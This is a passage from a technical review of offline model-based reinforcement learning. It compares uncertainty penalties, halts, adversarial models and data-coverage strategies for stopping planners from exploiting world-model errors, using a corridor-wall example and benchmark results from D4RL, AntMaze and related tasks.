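An ordinary step in the middle of the floor would have a distance near 0, so either of the last two scores could flag the crossing. The whole-transition score also depends on the prediction. If the model had correctly predicted 5, the distance would be about 0.53, because similar recorded steps ended closer to 5 than to 5.5. In a corridor without a wall, 5.5 would be correct but would still have a distance of 0.86, so the lower distance for 5 doesn't show that the score can recognise a wall.

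A planner could also reduce the score by crossing the wall in smaller steps. Under rule A, it could go from 4.8 to 5 and then to 5.2, and each transition would be only about 0.24 from a recorded one. A stricter threshold would catch these transitions, but it would also reject more harmless actions in thinly covered parts of the floor. If the recordings came within 0.01 of a very thin wall on both sides, the distances could be too small to notice.

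### How well the scores track real errors

Researchers can test whether a score predicts errors by replaying the model's predictions in a simulator. Qiao and colleagues did this with 15 D4RL datasets from three simulated running robots. For each dataset, they trained an ensemble and then a policy inside it, without penalising uncertain predictions. They ran the policy in the model for 100 steps from each of 100 recorded states, which gave 10,000 predicted transitions. They then repeated each state and action in the simulator to measure the error in the predicted next state.

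They then calculated the rank correlation between each score and the error, as Lu and colleagues did in a 2021 study of offline model-based methods. A correlation of 1 means the score puts the predictions in exactly the order of their errors. The average correlation over the 15 datasets was 0.83 for SUMO, 0.71 for the largest difference between any two networks' predictions, and 0.70 for MOPO's predicted variance. It was only 0.14 for a score that compares one network's Gaussian with the combined Gaussian of the others. SUMO had the highest rank correlation on 11 datasets.

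The choice of input made a large difference. On six of the datasets, Qiao and colleagues repeated the test with parts of the transition left out:

| Input to the distance | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| State and next state | 0.56 |
| State and action | 0.63 |
| State, action and next state | 0.83 |

This supports scoring the whole transition. Part of the advantage may come from obviously wrong predictions, though, such as impossible body positions, which are far from all the recorded ones. If a model wrongly predicted a crossing into a familiar part of a maze, the predicted position would be close to recorded ones.

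The test is also weak evidence about new actions in familiar states, because after many steps inside a model both the states and the actions may be unfamiliar, and the correlations combine the two. A correlation could also be high even if the scores missed a group of wall crossings. If 100 of the 10,000 transitions had the largest errors and the lowest scores, they would reduce a rank correlation by only about 0.06. A planner that searches for the best routes might still choose from those 100.

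In one test, Wang and colleagues took 5,000 recorded state-action pairs and made a second set by adding Gaussian noise to only the actions. DOSER flagged an action as unfamiliar if its reconstruction error was higher than that of 99% of the recorded actions. It flagged 58% of the altered actions at a noise scale of 0.5, 97% at 1, and 100% at 5, and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the originals.

Actions in these robot tasks normally range from −1 to 1, so noise with a scale of 5 mostly produces values outside that range, which any detector should catch. At a scale of 0.5, some altered actions remain close to the originals, and it may be reasonable for a detector to miss those. The test measures only whether DOSER detects a change in the action, so it doesn't show whether DOSER can tell when the transition model predicts the action's result badly.

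Some unfamiliar actions are worth trying, and Wang and colleagues argue that a well-trained model predicts the outcomes of moderately unfamiliar actions reliably enough to identify the worthwhile ones. In one experiment, they replaced the model trained for 100,000 updates with versions saved after 10,000 and 20,000. The policy's returns fell on both datasets they tried. On one, DOSER with a poorly trained model could do worse than a version that penalises every unfamiliar action and uses no transition model.

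In another experiment, they trained five models and made DOSER penalise any unfamiliar action on which the models disagreed more than they did on 99% of the recorded data. Fewer than 5% of actions exceeded this limit, and the penalty did not noticeably improve results. They take this as a further sign that the model generalises well, but suggest that five networks may be too few to capture the uncertainty.

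Neither experiment measured the model's error on an unfamiliar action. The early versions were probably worse on familiar actions too, and five networks with the same error would also disagree very little. Returns provide somewhat better evidence. On all nine datasets compared, the full method scored 0.1 to 4.2 points higher than the version that penalises every unfamiliar action, although several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

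It is plausible that the model's predictions for these actions were often useful, because the robots run on open ground, where a slightly stronger push from a motor usually has a slightly larger effect. This is like predicting a longer step across the middle of the corridor, and success there doesn't show that the model would correctly predict what happens at a wall.

Disagreement also grows as a rollout gets longer. Liu and colleagues observed this in four sets of tasks, including simulated driving and first-person mazes. A single limit for all depths would reject many ordinary predictions late in a rollout, so they compare each prediction with others made at the same depth. They do not report how closely the disagreement matches the true error at any depth.

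Once the agent acts, it can compare the prediction with what happened. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) uses this comparison to detect when an environment has changed since training. In one test case, a door looks the same as before but no longer opens, even with the key. The detector compares the latent state predicted from the agent's history with the one inferred after the new image arrives. It derives its alarm threshold from the world model, so nobody has to set one by hand.

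A similar comparison in the corridor would reveal the error after one collision, when the model predicts 5.5 and the agent observes 5. This comparison can't help a planner reject the step beforehand, and an offline method that trains a policy entirely on imagined transitions has no new observations to compare with the model's predictions.

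## Penalties, halts and shortened rollouts

Offline reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract a detector's unreliability score from the reward, so that actions poorly covered by the training data receive less reward in the model. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) derived such a penalty from a bound on the gap between a policy's predicted and real returns.

### From one wrong step to a wrong return

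The return of a policy π is its expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ per step. We write η for the real return and η̂ for the return predicted by the model, and assume the reward function is known. To compare the two, we define W_j as the return when π acts inside the model for the first j steps and in the real environment from then on. Then W_0 = η, and W_j approaches η̂ as j grows.

W_j and W_{j+1} differ in a single transition, which comes from the environment in the first case and from the model in the second. Everything after it happens in the real environment. If V(s) is the real return of π starting from state s, the effect of replacing that transition is

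G(s,a) = E_model[V(s′)] − E_real[V(s′)]

Adding up these effects over all steps gives

η̂ − η = γ E[ Σ γᵗ G(s_t, a_t) ]

where the states and actions come from running π in the model. The equation is exact. A prediction error matters only to the extent that it changes what the agent could earn afterwards.

In the earlier example of the wall with a door off to one side, the agent is at 4.5 and the goal is at 7. Arriving earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Under rule A, a policy that always takes full steps right arrives on the third step, so its predicted return is 0.9², or 0.81. In reality it gets stuck at 5 and earns nothing. The first step accounts for the whole gap. An agent that really stood at 5.5 would arrive two steps later, so V(5.5) is 0.9, while V(5) is 0, so G is 0.9 and γG is 0.81.

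Computing G requires the real dynamics, so Yu and colleagues replace it with an upper bound equal to a constant c times the distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, c can be r_max/(1 − γ), the largest possible return, and the distance is the total variation, which is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, c can be L instead, and when the predicted and real next states are both certain, the distance between the distributions is the distance between those two states. This second bound accounts for the size of an error, but it fails at a thin wall, where V jumps from 0 on one side to 0.9 on the other.

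### How large the penalty must be

Let u(s,a) be an estimate of the model's error. The guarantee requires u to be at least as large as the true distance for every state-action pair. With λ = γc, it then follows that

η ≥ E[ Σ γᵗ (r(s_t,a_t) − λu(s_t,a_t)) ]

The right side is the return that the model predicts when λu is subtracted from every reward. A policy with a high penalised return must therefore have a real return at least as high. Yu and colleagues also prove that the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return satisfies

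η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λ E[ Σ γᵗ u(s_t,a_t) ]

for every other policy π. So π̂ does nearly as well as any policy whose route through the model has a low total u. That normally includes the behaviour policy, because the model learned from its data.

In practice, u is often a length, such as the spread of the predicted positions. Suppose it equals the true error, which is 0.5 for the step from 4.5 and 0 everywhere else. The false shortcut then has a penalised return of 0.81 − 0.5λ. The door route takes 12 steps and has a return of 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, so it scores higher than the shortcut once λ exceeds about 0.99. If u is 0 for the step through the wall, the shortcut's penalised return stays at 0.81 for any λ.

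A score above zero can also fail. Suppose a Gaussian model predicts a standard deviation of 0.05 for every step, both at the wall and on the open floor, and the penalty uses that value as u. The discounted penalties add up to 0.14λ on the three-step shortcut and 0.36λ on the twelve-step door route, so raising λ widens the shortcut's lead. The penalty can remove the shortcut only if u is sufficiently higher at the wall than along the door route.

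MOPO uses the predicted variance as u, the same measure that hardly changed when Chen and colleagues deleted training data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee, and they treat λ as a setting to tune. The penalty still helped in their 2020 experiments, including two with robots running on open ground. In the first, the data showed a four-legged robot running forward, and the task was to run at a 30-degree angle. The return was 14 without the penalty and 2,531 with it, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode. In the second, a simulated cheetah had to jump while running, and the penalty raised the return from 2,971 to 4,017.

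### Halts, lowered values and adversarial models

*MOReL* (2020), by Kidambi and colleagues, uses a halt instead of a graded penalty. A detector sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown, and every unknown pair leads to HALT, an extra state with a reward of −κ that the agent can't leave. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the detector counts a pair as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold.

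If the detector flags the step from 4.5, the shortcut scores lower than the door route for any positive κ. But a single flagged step on the door route would rule out that route as well. Yu and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer a graded penalty, which lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to states covered by the training data.

Some methods end a rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its form of truncation is equivalent to a MOReL-style halt in which the final state has a reward of zero. Whether a reward of zero deters the agent depends on the other rewards. Some methods for AntMaze subtract 1 from every reward, so each step before the goal has a reward of -1. With those rewards, a halt with zero reward would be almost as attractive as reaching the goal.

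COMBO, a method from 2021, changes the value function instead. Its training loss includes a term that lowers the values of model-generated state-action pairs and raises those of recorded ones. Srinivasan and Knottenbelt describe this as penalising all action values from synthetic samples. COMBO needs no uncertainty score, but it lowers these values whether or not the model's predictions are correct. In the corridor, the door route would avoid this penalty only if the recordings included it.

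*RAMBO-RL* (2022) changes the transition model. Training alternates between updating the policy to get more reward in the model and updating the model to reduce that reward while still fitting the recorded transitions. No recorded transition covers a full step from 4.5, so training can move the model's prediction from 5.5 to a less valuable position. The new prediction might be 5, which is correct, or 3, which is wrong but also removes the shortcut. However, the same network predicts steps on the open floor, and having to fit those steps probably limits how far this prediction can move.

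*Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (Park and Lee, 2024) introduced LEQ, which learns cautious values from the spread of simulated returns. With ordinary squared error, an action's value Q would be the average of those returns. LEQ gives returns below Q a weight of 1 − τ and returns above it a weight of τ, with τ below one half, which makes Q lower. Suppose half the simulated returns are 0.81 and half are 0. Their average is 0.41, but with τ = 0.1 Q is 0.08, well below the 0.31 of the door route. But if every network in the ensemble predicts passage, all the returns are 0.81 and Q is also 0.81.

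*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2023) describes a method with the same weakness. The method draws several possible next states from the ensemble and makes the low-value ones more likely. This can remove the shortcut only if at least one network predicts that the wall holds.

### The AntMaze record

AntMaze has been hard for these methods. The table gives success rates as percentages for the six standard D4RL mazes, taken from Park and Lee and from Ni and colleagues. MOBILE penalises uncertainty in the value estimates, and CBOP makes cautious value estimates from thousands of rollouts. ADMPO, from 2025, uses a model that can predict across different numbers of steps. NEUBAY, Ni and colleagues' own method, uses no penalty.

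| Method | U-maze | U-maze, diverse | Medium, play | Medium, diverse | Large, play | Large, diverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CBOP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| COMBO | 80.3 | 57.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RAMBO | 25.0 | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 | 0 | 2.4 |
| MOBILE, modified by Park and Lee | 53.8 | 22.5 | 54.0 | 49.5 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| ADMPO | 88.4 | 81.7 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 8.3 | 0 |
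| LEQ | 94.4 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 46.2 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| NEUBAY | 66.1 | 74.4 | 12.8 | 19.4 | 0 | 0.5 |

A breadth-first search planned the recorded routes, and Ni and colleagues describe the resulting paths as narrow corridors without collisions. This is similar to the careful data in the corridor example.

Park and Lee provide the most direct evidence. LEQ's results in the medium mazes varied a lot between training runs, with standard deviations of 33.0 and 23.2. Park and Lee found places in these mazes where a wall separates two very close positions, and all the learned models predicted that the robot could pass through the wall. The agent then planned short, impossible routes. This also fits LEQ's scores, which are no better in the medium mazes than in the large ones, even though the distances are shorter. Park and Lee show examples of these routes but don't count how many failures the routes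 caused.

They suggest that a better model or a larger ensemble might help. The first idea has some support, since Chen and colleagues improved LEQ's results in most of the mazes they tested by giving it their own transition model. When Ni and colleagues increased NEUBAY's ensemble from 5 networks to 100, success rose from 0.8% to 12.8% in one medium maze and from 11.3% to 19.4% in the other, but these gains are small compared with the variation between runs.

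The walls don't explain all of the zeros. Park and Lee reimplemented MOBILE with several of LEQ's technical improvements, and its eight scores, including two for a still larger maze, added up to 14 out of 800. They then reduced the weight of simulated data in the value loss from 95% to 25%, and the total rose to 213. Changing the discount factor and the rollout length as well raised it to 285. MOBILE kept its penalty throughout, which means much of the original failure came from how it mixed real and simulated data.

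Rigter, who developed RAMBO, is unsure whether poor AntMaze results come from inaccurate models or from a deeper limitation of model-based methods. He cites a suggestion that the robots go outside the training data and run into walls. The success of reverse rollouts is consistent with this. So far, false passages have been observed to cause some failures in the medium mazes. They may plausibly cause failures elsewhere too, but this has not been measured.

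The scores have other problems. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) points out that the recorded robots pursued many goals, while the test always uses the same one. When the test used random goals, existing offline algorithms struggled. Park and Lee give LEQ the true rule for when an episode ends. With a learned rule, its total score over the eight mazes fell from 462 to 233.

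### Failure with a perfect model

MOPO's theorem assumes that the algorithm finds the best policy for the penalised model, but in practice most methods train on short rollouts that start from recorded states. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that using short rollouts can make training fail even when every prediction is correct.

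Suppose the recorded positions in an open corridor run from 0 to 2, steps are at most 1, and each rollout lasts two steps. The agent can reach 3.5 on the second step but never on the first. Position 3.5 therefore appears only as the last state of a rollout, and the agent never tries an action there. Training uses the value of 3.5 to update the values of earlier positions, but never updates the value of 3.5 itself. If that value starts too high, the policy learns to head for 3.5, and training never corrects the overestimate.

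Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned transition model with the real simulator and changing nothing else. With no model error, every uncertainty penalty is zero, so all the penalty methods become the same algorithm. On medium-quality recordings from Hopper, a one-legged robot, the score fell from 106.6 for MOBILE with its learned model to 17.2 with the real simulator. On the corresponding Walker2d data, it fell from 87.7 to 7.2. On HalfCheetah, two of the three scores barely changed.

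They also built a small task in which a point moves across a plane. The task lasted 30 steps, but training used 10-step rollouts. The estimated values grew without limit, and the policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary position at the edge of its reach. Supplying the correct values at such positions fixed the problem, although these positions made up only 0.4% of the states in training.

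Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties had been working largely by accident. Model uncertainty tends to grow with distance from the data, and the states at the edge of reach are usually far from the data too. Their method, RAVL, trains several value networks and uses their lowest estimate for each next state. The estimates vary most for states whose values the networks have never updated, so those states get low estimates. With the real simulator, RAVL scored 101.6 on the Hopper data and 101.2 on the Walker2d data.

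The argument is convincing for these robots, whose learned models are very accurate. In one failed run with a learned model, the predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones. They would have needed to be around 100 million to explain the estimated values. But at a wall, the model error would remain. In the corridor, a simulated agent crosses to 5.5 on its first step and then continues to the goal. The estimated value at 5.5 gets plenty of updates, all based on an impossible crossing, so RAVL would detect nothing unusual. Sims and colleagues treat model error as a separate problem and suggest adding an uncertainty penalty where it matters.

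### Planning without a penalty

A penalty makes the agent avoid actions whose results are uncertain, even if some of those actions are better than anything in the data. Ni and colleagues show this drawback with their two-armed slot machine. The recorded player always chose arm 0, which pays out half the time, so the 1,000 recorded pulls include no pulls of arm 1. In the test, arm 1 paid out with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and each agent had 100 pulls.

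With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose arm 0 and won about half the time. NEUBAY trains a policy with memory on many plausible models and maximises its average return across them. The resulting agent tried arm 1 and then settled on the better arm. It did slightly worse than the penalised agent when arm 1 was worse, and much better when arm 1 was better. For example, an agent that tries arm 1 five times before choosing would win about 48% of the time if arm 1's chance of winning were 0.01, and 99% if it were 0.99.

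The same approach would work at the wall if the networks' predictions differed there. Suppose half of them predict that the agent will pass through and half predict that the wall will stop it. A policy trained on both could push once and then go to the door if the push fails. Its average return would be ½(0.81 + 0.9¹²), or 0.55, compared with 0.31 for going directly to the door. At a real wall its return would be 0.28, which is 0.03 less than going directly to the door, provided that bumping into the wall does no damage. If all the networks have learned rule A, however, every simulated push succeeds, so the policy never learns to go to the door after a failed push.

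NEUBAY trains 128 networks, keeps the 100 that are most accurate on held-out data, and uses one of these for each rollout. The rollout starts from a recorded history and continues until the episode ends or the ensemble's disagreement exceeds its highest value on the recorded data. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th-percentile rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. Long rollouts usually let model errors build up, but they also reduce the problem that Sims and colleagues identified, because the value of a rollout's last state is multiplied by γᴴ, where H is the number of steps. With γ = 0.99, that value has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.08 after 256, so an error in it matters much less after the longer rollout.

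The experiments support this explanation. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off to the 90th percentile of the recorded disagreement, most rollouts became short, the estimated values rose far too high, and the average score on D4RL's running robots fell from 80.1 to 22.5. On one Hopper dataset, fixed 10-step rollouts scored 3.2, compared with 114.8 for adaptive-length rollouts. NEUBAY also rescales its networks' internal signals, which limits how much a prediction can change in one step. Without this rescaling, the errors grew explosively in 16 of 18 tests.

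Memory made little difference to the average scores on the running robots, but removing it in AntMaze cut the average from 43.2 to 1.3 over the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero. Ni and colleagues attribute the drop to uncertainty about the maze layout, which the agent has to resolve as it moves.

### Current scores

The next table gives average scores on 12 datasets from D4RL and 9 from NeoRL, a benchmark with the same kinds of robots but less varied recordings. The scores come from a 2026 comparison by Ni and colleagues, which uses a tuned version of MOPO on D4RL. A dash means the comparison has no score.

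| Method | How it limits the use of model errors | D4RL | NeoRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | Penalty on predicted variance | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| COMBO | Lower values on simulated data | 66.8 | 49.0 |
| RAMBO | Adversarially trained model | 68.9 | – |
| LEQ | Low estimate of simulated returns | 76.9 | 63.6 |
| MOBILE | Penalty on value uncertainty | 80.0 | 60.7 |
| MoMo | Rollouts cut when they leave the data | 80.9 | – |
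| VIPO | Penalty, with an extra loss in model training | 83.6 | 73.3 |
| NEUBAY | Rollouts cut at high disagreement, no penalty | 80.1 | 64.7 |

These scores probably overstate how well the methods work. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment, which they say is common practice for the methods they compare with. Someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't choose λ that way.

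NEUBAY does best when the recorded behaviour is poor or fairly varied. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Cautious methods have the advantage on narrow data, where staying close to decent behaviour gives a good score and the model was trained on few alternatives. Adding a moderate penalty to NEUBAY raised its score on one narrow Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, but heavy penalties clearly lowered its scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets.

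AntMaze doesn't fit this pattern. Most of its datasets are narrow, yet even a small penalty cut NEUBAY's average over the same four mazes from 43.2 to 5.0. The agent gets no reward until it reaches the goal, and a penalty may discourage it from travelling that far. LEQ, which estimates returns conservatively but doesn't penalise individual steps, remains well ahead there. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty for safety-critical uses, where trying unfamiliar actions could be too dangerous.

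## Training data that covers the missing actions

Penalties and halts steer an agent away from actions the data don't cover, but they add no information about what those actions do. An agent that can still act in the real environment can try the false shortcut and record the result.

In the corridor, an agent whose model has learned rule A plans to walk through the wall. It takes a full step right from 4.5, stops at 5 and records the collision. If it replans before retraining, it pushes right again from 5, where the model predicts 6, and stays at 5. After 200 collisions, rule A is wrong by a full unit on nearly all of them. Adding these collisions to 10,000 rows from the open floor raises rule A's mean squared error by about 0.02, nearly 800 times as much as adding the single collision considered earlier.

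Almost all of these rows show the same action at the same position, so the network may learn only that full steps from 5 fail. If it still predicts that the agent can get through from 4.5, the planner will try that too, and the agent will record another failure. The planner's tendency to choose actions whose outcomes the model mispredicts now helps, because the agent collects data where the model needs correcting.

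An agent can collect data on a missing action only if it tries that action. If the model wrongly predicts a wall across an open door, the planner is unlikely to send the agent through it. The new data also needs enough weight in training. Among 10 million old rows, 200 collisions would add only 0.00002 to the training error, unless training samples them more often. The collisions must also be safe to collect. They do no damage in a simulator, but one could break a robot arm. Gentle bumps may be enough if the network generalizes from them to harder pushes.

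### Learning from one's own mistakes

In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of correction matters by training DreamerV3 agents on 31 simulated tasks. An active agent collected its own data for a million steps. A passive agent, with different initial weights, then trained on all of that data and collected none of its own. A "tandem" agent received the same training batches as the active agent, in the same order.

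The passive and tandem agents often did worse, despite having the same data. In a maze with a point-like agent, only the active agent reached the goal. The median location on its final path had 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 on the passive agent's path and 37 on the tandem agent's. Each new network made its own errors, and its policy drifted into places the active agent had seldom visited. In one such place, the passive agent's model placed the agent near the goal when it was far away. Chen and colleagues did not count predicted wall crossings, so it isn't clear how many of the failures involved them.

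The transition model accounted for only part of the gap between the two agents. When the tandem agent received an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every training step, the gap almost disappeared for a hopping robot but remained large for a four-legged one.

Passive agents did even worse when they trained only on the second half of the active agent's recordings, which served as expert data. Exploratory data, collected by rewarding an agent for visiting places where an ensemble's predictions disagreed, helped more. Passive agents trained on this data matched ordinary active agents in some tasks but fell well short in two hard tasks, where much of the exploration was irrelevant. Rewarding both exploration and task progress gave better results in one of those two tasks.

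A passive agent often matched the active one after collecting a little data of its own. Collecting 2,000 steps after every 20,000, or 10% of the original dataset, restored most of the lost performance. An adaptive version needed 5.67% on average. Every 5,000 steps, it ran four test episodes and collected more data only if the model's loss on them was more than 1.35 times its loss on the recordings.

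The 5.67% figure doesn't include the test episodes. If an episode lasts 500 steps, four of them take 2,000 steps, as many as the agent collects after a failed check. On a real robot, collisions during those tests would do as much damage as collisions during data collection.

### Is it chiefly a coverage problem?

Hansen and Wang argue that insufficient coverage is the main cause of such errors in world models. Their dataset, MMBench2, contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including 10 that they held out to test transfer. The recorded actions come from experts, random choice, human players and several other sources. One of these sources consists of expert actions that are sometimes shrunk, reversed or set to zero. Reversing a careful agent's step back from 4.5 would produce a push towards the wall from that position, which the corridor data lacks.

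They sort their 350-million-parameter model's errors into three types. In a perceptual error, the encoder and decoder change the scene before the model predicts anything, as with the wrong maze walls described earlier. In an action-marginalized error, the model largely ignores the action. In a scene-diverging error, something impossible happens during a rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point. A predicted wall crossing would also be of this type.

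In their shuffled-action test, Hansen and Wang divide the prediction error with shuffled actions by the error with the correct ones, and count the actions as ignored if this ratio is below 1.1. They also compute three warning signals that need no extra training:

- **Round-trip residual:** decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode it again, and measure how much the latent state has changed.
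- **Flow instability:** measure how much the predicted next state changes during the later denoising steps.
- **Inter-seed variance:** repeat the prediction from different random noise and measure the spread.

Each signal is divided by the usual amount of movement in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, all three signals had a rank correlation with rollout error of about 0.80 in absolute value.

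However, movement alone identified tasks with diverging rollouts nearly as well as the three signals did, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.92 to 0.94. The three signals had a clearer advantage in identifying tasks with ignored actions, where their AUROC was 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for movement alone.

None of the signals would likely catch the basic error in the corridor. An agent at 5.5 is easy to draw and encode again, and a model that has learned x + a would predict that position whatever random noise it is given. But for the door that opens at random, the inter-seed variance would be high even if the model were perfect.

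#### Sampling evenly, and adding new data

The training set has 260 episodes per task, but episodes last from 25 to 1,000 steps. If training samples all frames equally, the 20 tasks with the fewest frames supply only 0.7% of the examples. Sampling tasks equally raises their share to 10%. Hansen and Wang trained the model further in this way, and the shuffled-action ratio rose by 0.29. When they sampled tasks equally for the encoder and decoder but not for the transition model, the same number of extra training steps raised the ratio by only 0.02. This is good evidence that the sampling, not the extra training, made the model more responsive to actions.

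Resampling can give rare examples more weight in training. Sampling the corridor's single collision 100 times as often would raise its contribution to the error from 0.000025 to about 0.0025. But resampling can't help if the data contains no collisions.

For the 10 unseen tasks, Hansen and Wang therefore collected 50 new trajectories per task from each of several sources and fine-tuned the model on them. The curiosity-driven source picked trajectories with a high predicted round-trip residual. In the table, rollout gain measures how much closer the predicted images are to the real ones than a copy of the last observed frame is. The planning score runs from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

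| Fine-tuning data | Rollout gain (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No-op (the agent does nothing) | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Data collected through curiosity-driven exploration led to about 90% of the score achieved with expert or human data, without needing an expert. But fine-tuning on no-op or random data made planning worse than not fine-tuning, even though it greatly improved the predicted images. This may be because these recordings seldom included the states that matter for the tasks.

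Another possible reason is that the planner starts its search from actions proposed by a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. If fine-tuning updated this network too, it would have learned to do nothing from no-op data and to take good actions from expert data. The scores may therefore measure imitation as well as prediction quality. They are also noisy because each task had only three test episodes. On 10 familiar tasks, no-op data raised the score from 0.256 to 0.316, and the combined data did worse than human play alone.

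#### Weighing the claim

Gaps in training data explain perceptual errors better than they explain other errors. On the unseen tasks, the encoder and decoder reconstructed images with a quality of only 17 dB, but fine-tuning raised this to 38 dB. A publicly available alternative trained on far more video reached 37 dB without fine-tuning.

The evidence is weaker for the other errors. The number of training frames for a task barely predicted whether the model would fail on it, with AUROCs of 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for diverging rollouts. Frame count is a crude measure of coverage, since thousands of frames can show the same movement. Distance to the nearest training data measures coverage more directly and had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.73, but it still predicted failures less well than the model's own signals.

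Missing data are the problem in the corridor with no recorded collisions, but more coverage would not fix every error. More recordings with the wrong position labels would have left the Wall model wrong, and a model trained with squared error would still put the agent halfway through the random door. Hansen and Wang show that better coverage can reduce many errors in one model on simulated tasks, but they do not show that insufficient coverage is the main cause of errors in general.

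### Training on planned and altered actions

In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Parthasarathy, Kalra, Agrawal and colleagues also tested two ways of preparing a world model for this kind of planning. Their first method, Online World Modeling, trains the model on the planner's own attempts:

1. Take a recorded trajectory and use its first and last states as the start and goal.
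2. Let the planner find actions that reach the goal in the model.
3. Run those actions in the real simulator.
4. Add the planned actions and their real results to the dataset, train the model, and repeat.

If the planner tries to cross a wall, step 3 produces the missing collision. But the goals come from recorded trajectories. In the careful corridor data, every trajectory starts and ends on the same side of the wall, so the planner is unlikely to try crossing it. To collect collisions there, someone would have to set goals on the far side.

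The simulator is also slower than the model. For Wall, it took about 4.5 seconds to run 25 steps, compared with 0.03 seconds for the model. At the simulator's speed, running the method's 1,920 Wall trajectories one after another would take about 2.4 hours.

Adversarial World Modeling needs no simulator. For each recorded transition, it makes a small random change to the latent state and the action, then moves both in the direction that would most increase the model's prediction error, keeping the total change within a small range. It then trains the model to predict the original next state from the altered inputs.

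This method adds no information about the wall. Suppose a recorded step of 0.4 takes the agent from 4.3 to 4.7. If the method changes only the action, to 0.5, the target is still 4.7, though the agent would reach 4.8. The training makes the model less sensitive to small changes, which gives the planner a smoother cost to optimize.

The table shows the percentage of goals reached with Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser.

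| Task | Planning | Original model | Online | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Single plan | 54 | 52 | 82 |
| PushT | With replanning | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| PointMaze | Single plan | 24 | 14 | 70 |
| PointMaze | With replanning | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| Wall | Single plan | 10 | 18 | 34 |
| Wall | With replanning | 80 | 80 | 94 |

Online training clearly helped only in PointMaze with replanning, and it made single plans there worse. Adversarial training helped in every case without any new real transitions. This is evidence against explaining the failures by coverage alone, at least for gradient-based planning, where an uneven cost function can mislead the search even if the predictions are fairly accurate. The comparison is not quite even, because online training used fewer trajectories on PushT and PointMaze. Wrong position labels in the released data may also have affected the Wall results.

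### Collisions in random data

Sobal and colleagues tested how PLDM, their planner with a learned latent transition model, performs with different kinds of training data. In their two-room environment, the recorded agents start at random places and head in random directions without regard to the walls, so the data includes collisions. Trained on 3 million of these transitions, PLDM reached 97.8% of its goals.

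With only a few thousand transitions, PLDM still reached almost 80%. Sobal and colleagues don't report the number of collisions, but the geometry allows a rough estimate. The environment is 64 units wide and the average step is about 1.2 units, so if positions and directions are evenly spread, about 1.2% of moves hit the middle wall. A few thousand transitions would then include only a few dozen collisions. However, PLDM replanned after every step, which can hide wrong predictions at the wall.

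PLDM also remained fairly robust when completely random actions replaced the steadier movements in the training data. Random agents kept returning to where they had been, and the two farthest points on a trajectory were about 10 units apart on average, compared with 28 for steadier agents. This hurt PLDM less than it hurt methods that learn from whole routes to a goal, because a transition model needs only individual steps.

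When no recorded trajectory passed through the door, PLDM's success rate dropped to 34.4%, but HILP reached every goal with the same data. HILP has no transition model. It learns a code in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy that moves in a chosen direction in that code. The restricted data therefore contained enough for one method to solve the task.

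In another experiment, the agents had to cross mazes that were not in the training data. The mazes were 4 by 4 grids with randomly placed walls, viewed from above. Sobal and colleagues trained the models on a million transitions of random actions, spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. PLDM generalised well from only five layouts and was the only one of six methods to keep succeeding as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

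A model whose input includes the walls can therefore apply what it learned from collisions in one maze to another. The corridor model receives only a position, so it can't learn about a wall at x = 12 from collisions at x = 5.

### How many collisions, and how to collect them

The number of collisions needed depends on how well the model generalises from them. A few dozen may be enough for PLDM in two simple rooms. An ordinary network in the corridor may need many varied collisions and enough free steps nearby to learn where the wall begins. None of these studies varied only the number of collisions, so there is no general figure.

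Random actions are the simplest source of this data when the space is small or the agent can start anywhere. They become inefficient when walls are far away. With random steps between −1 and 1, an agent takes about 75 steps to drift a typical distance of 5 from its starting point, but about 7,500 to drift 50.

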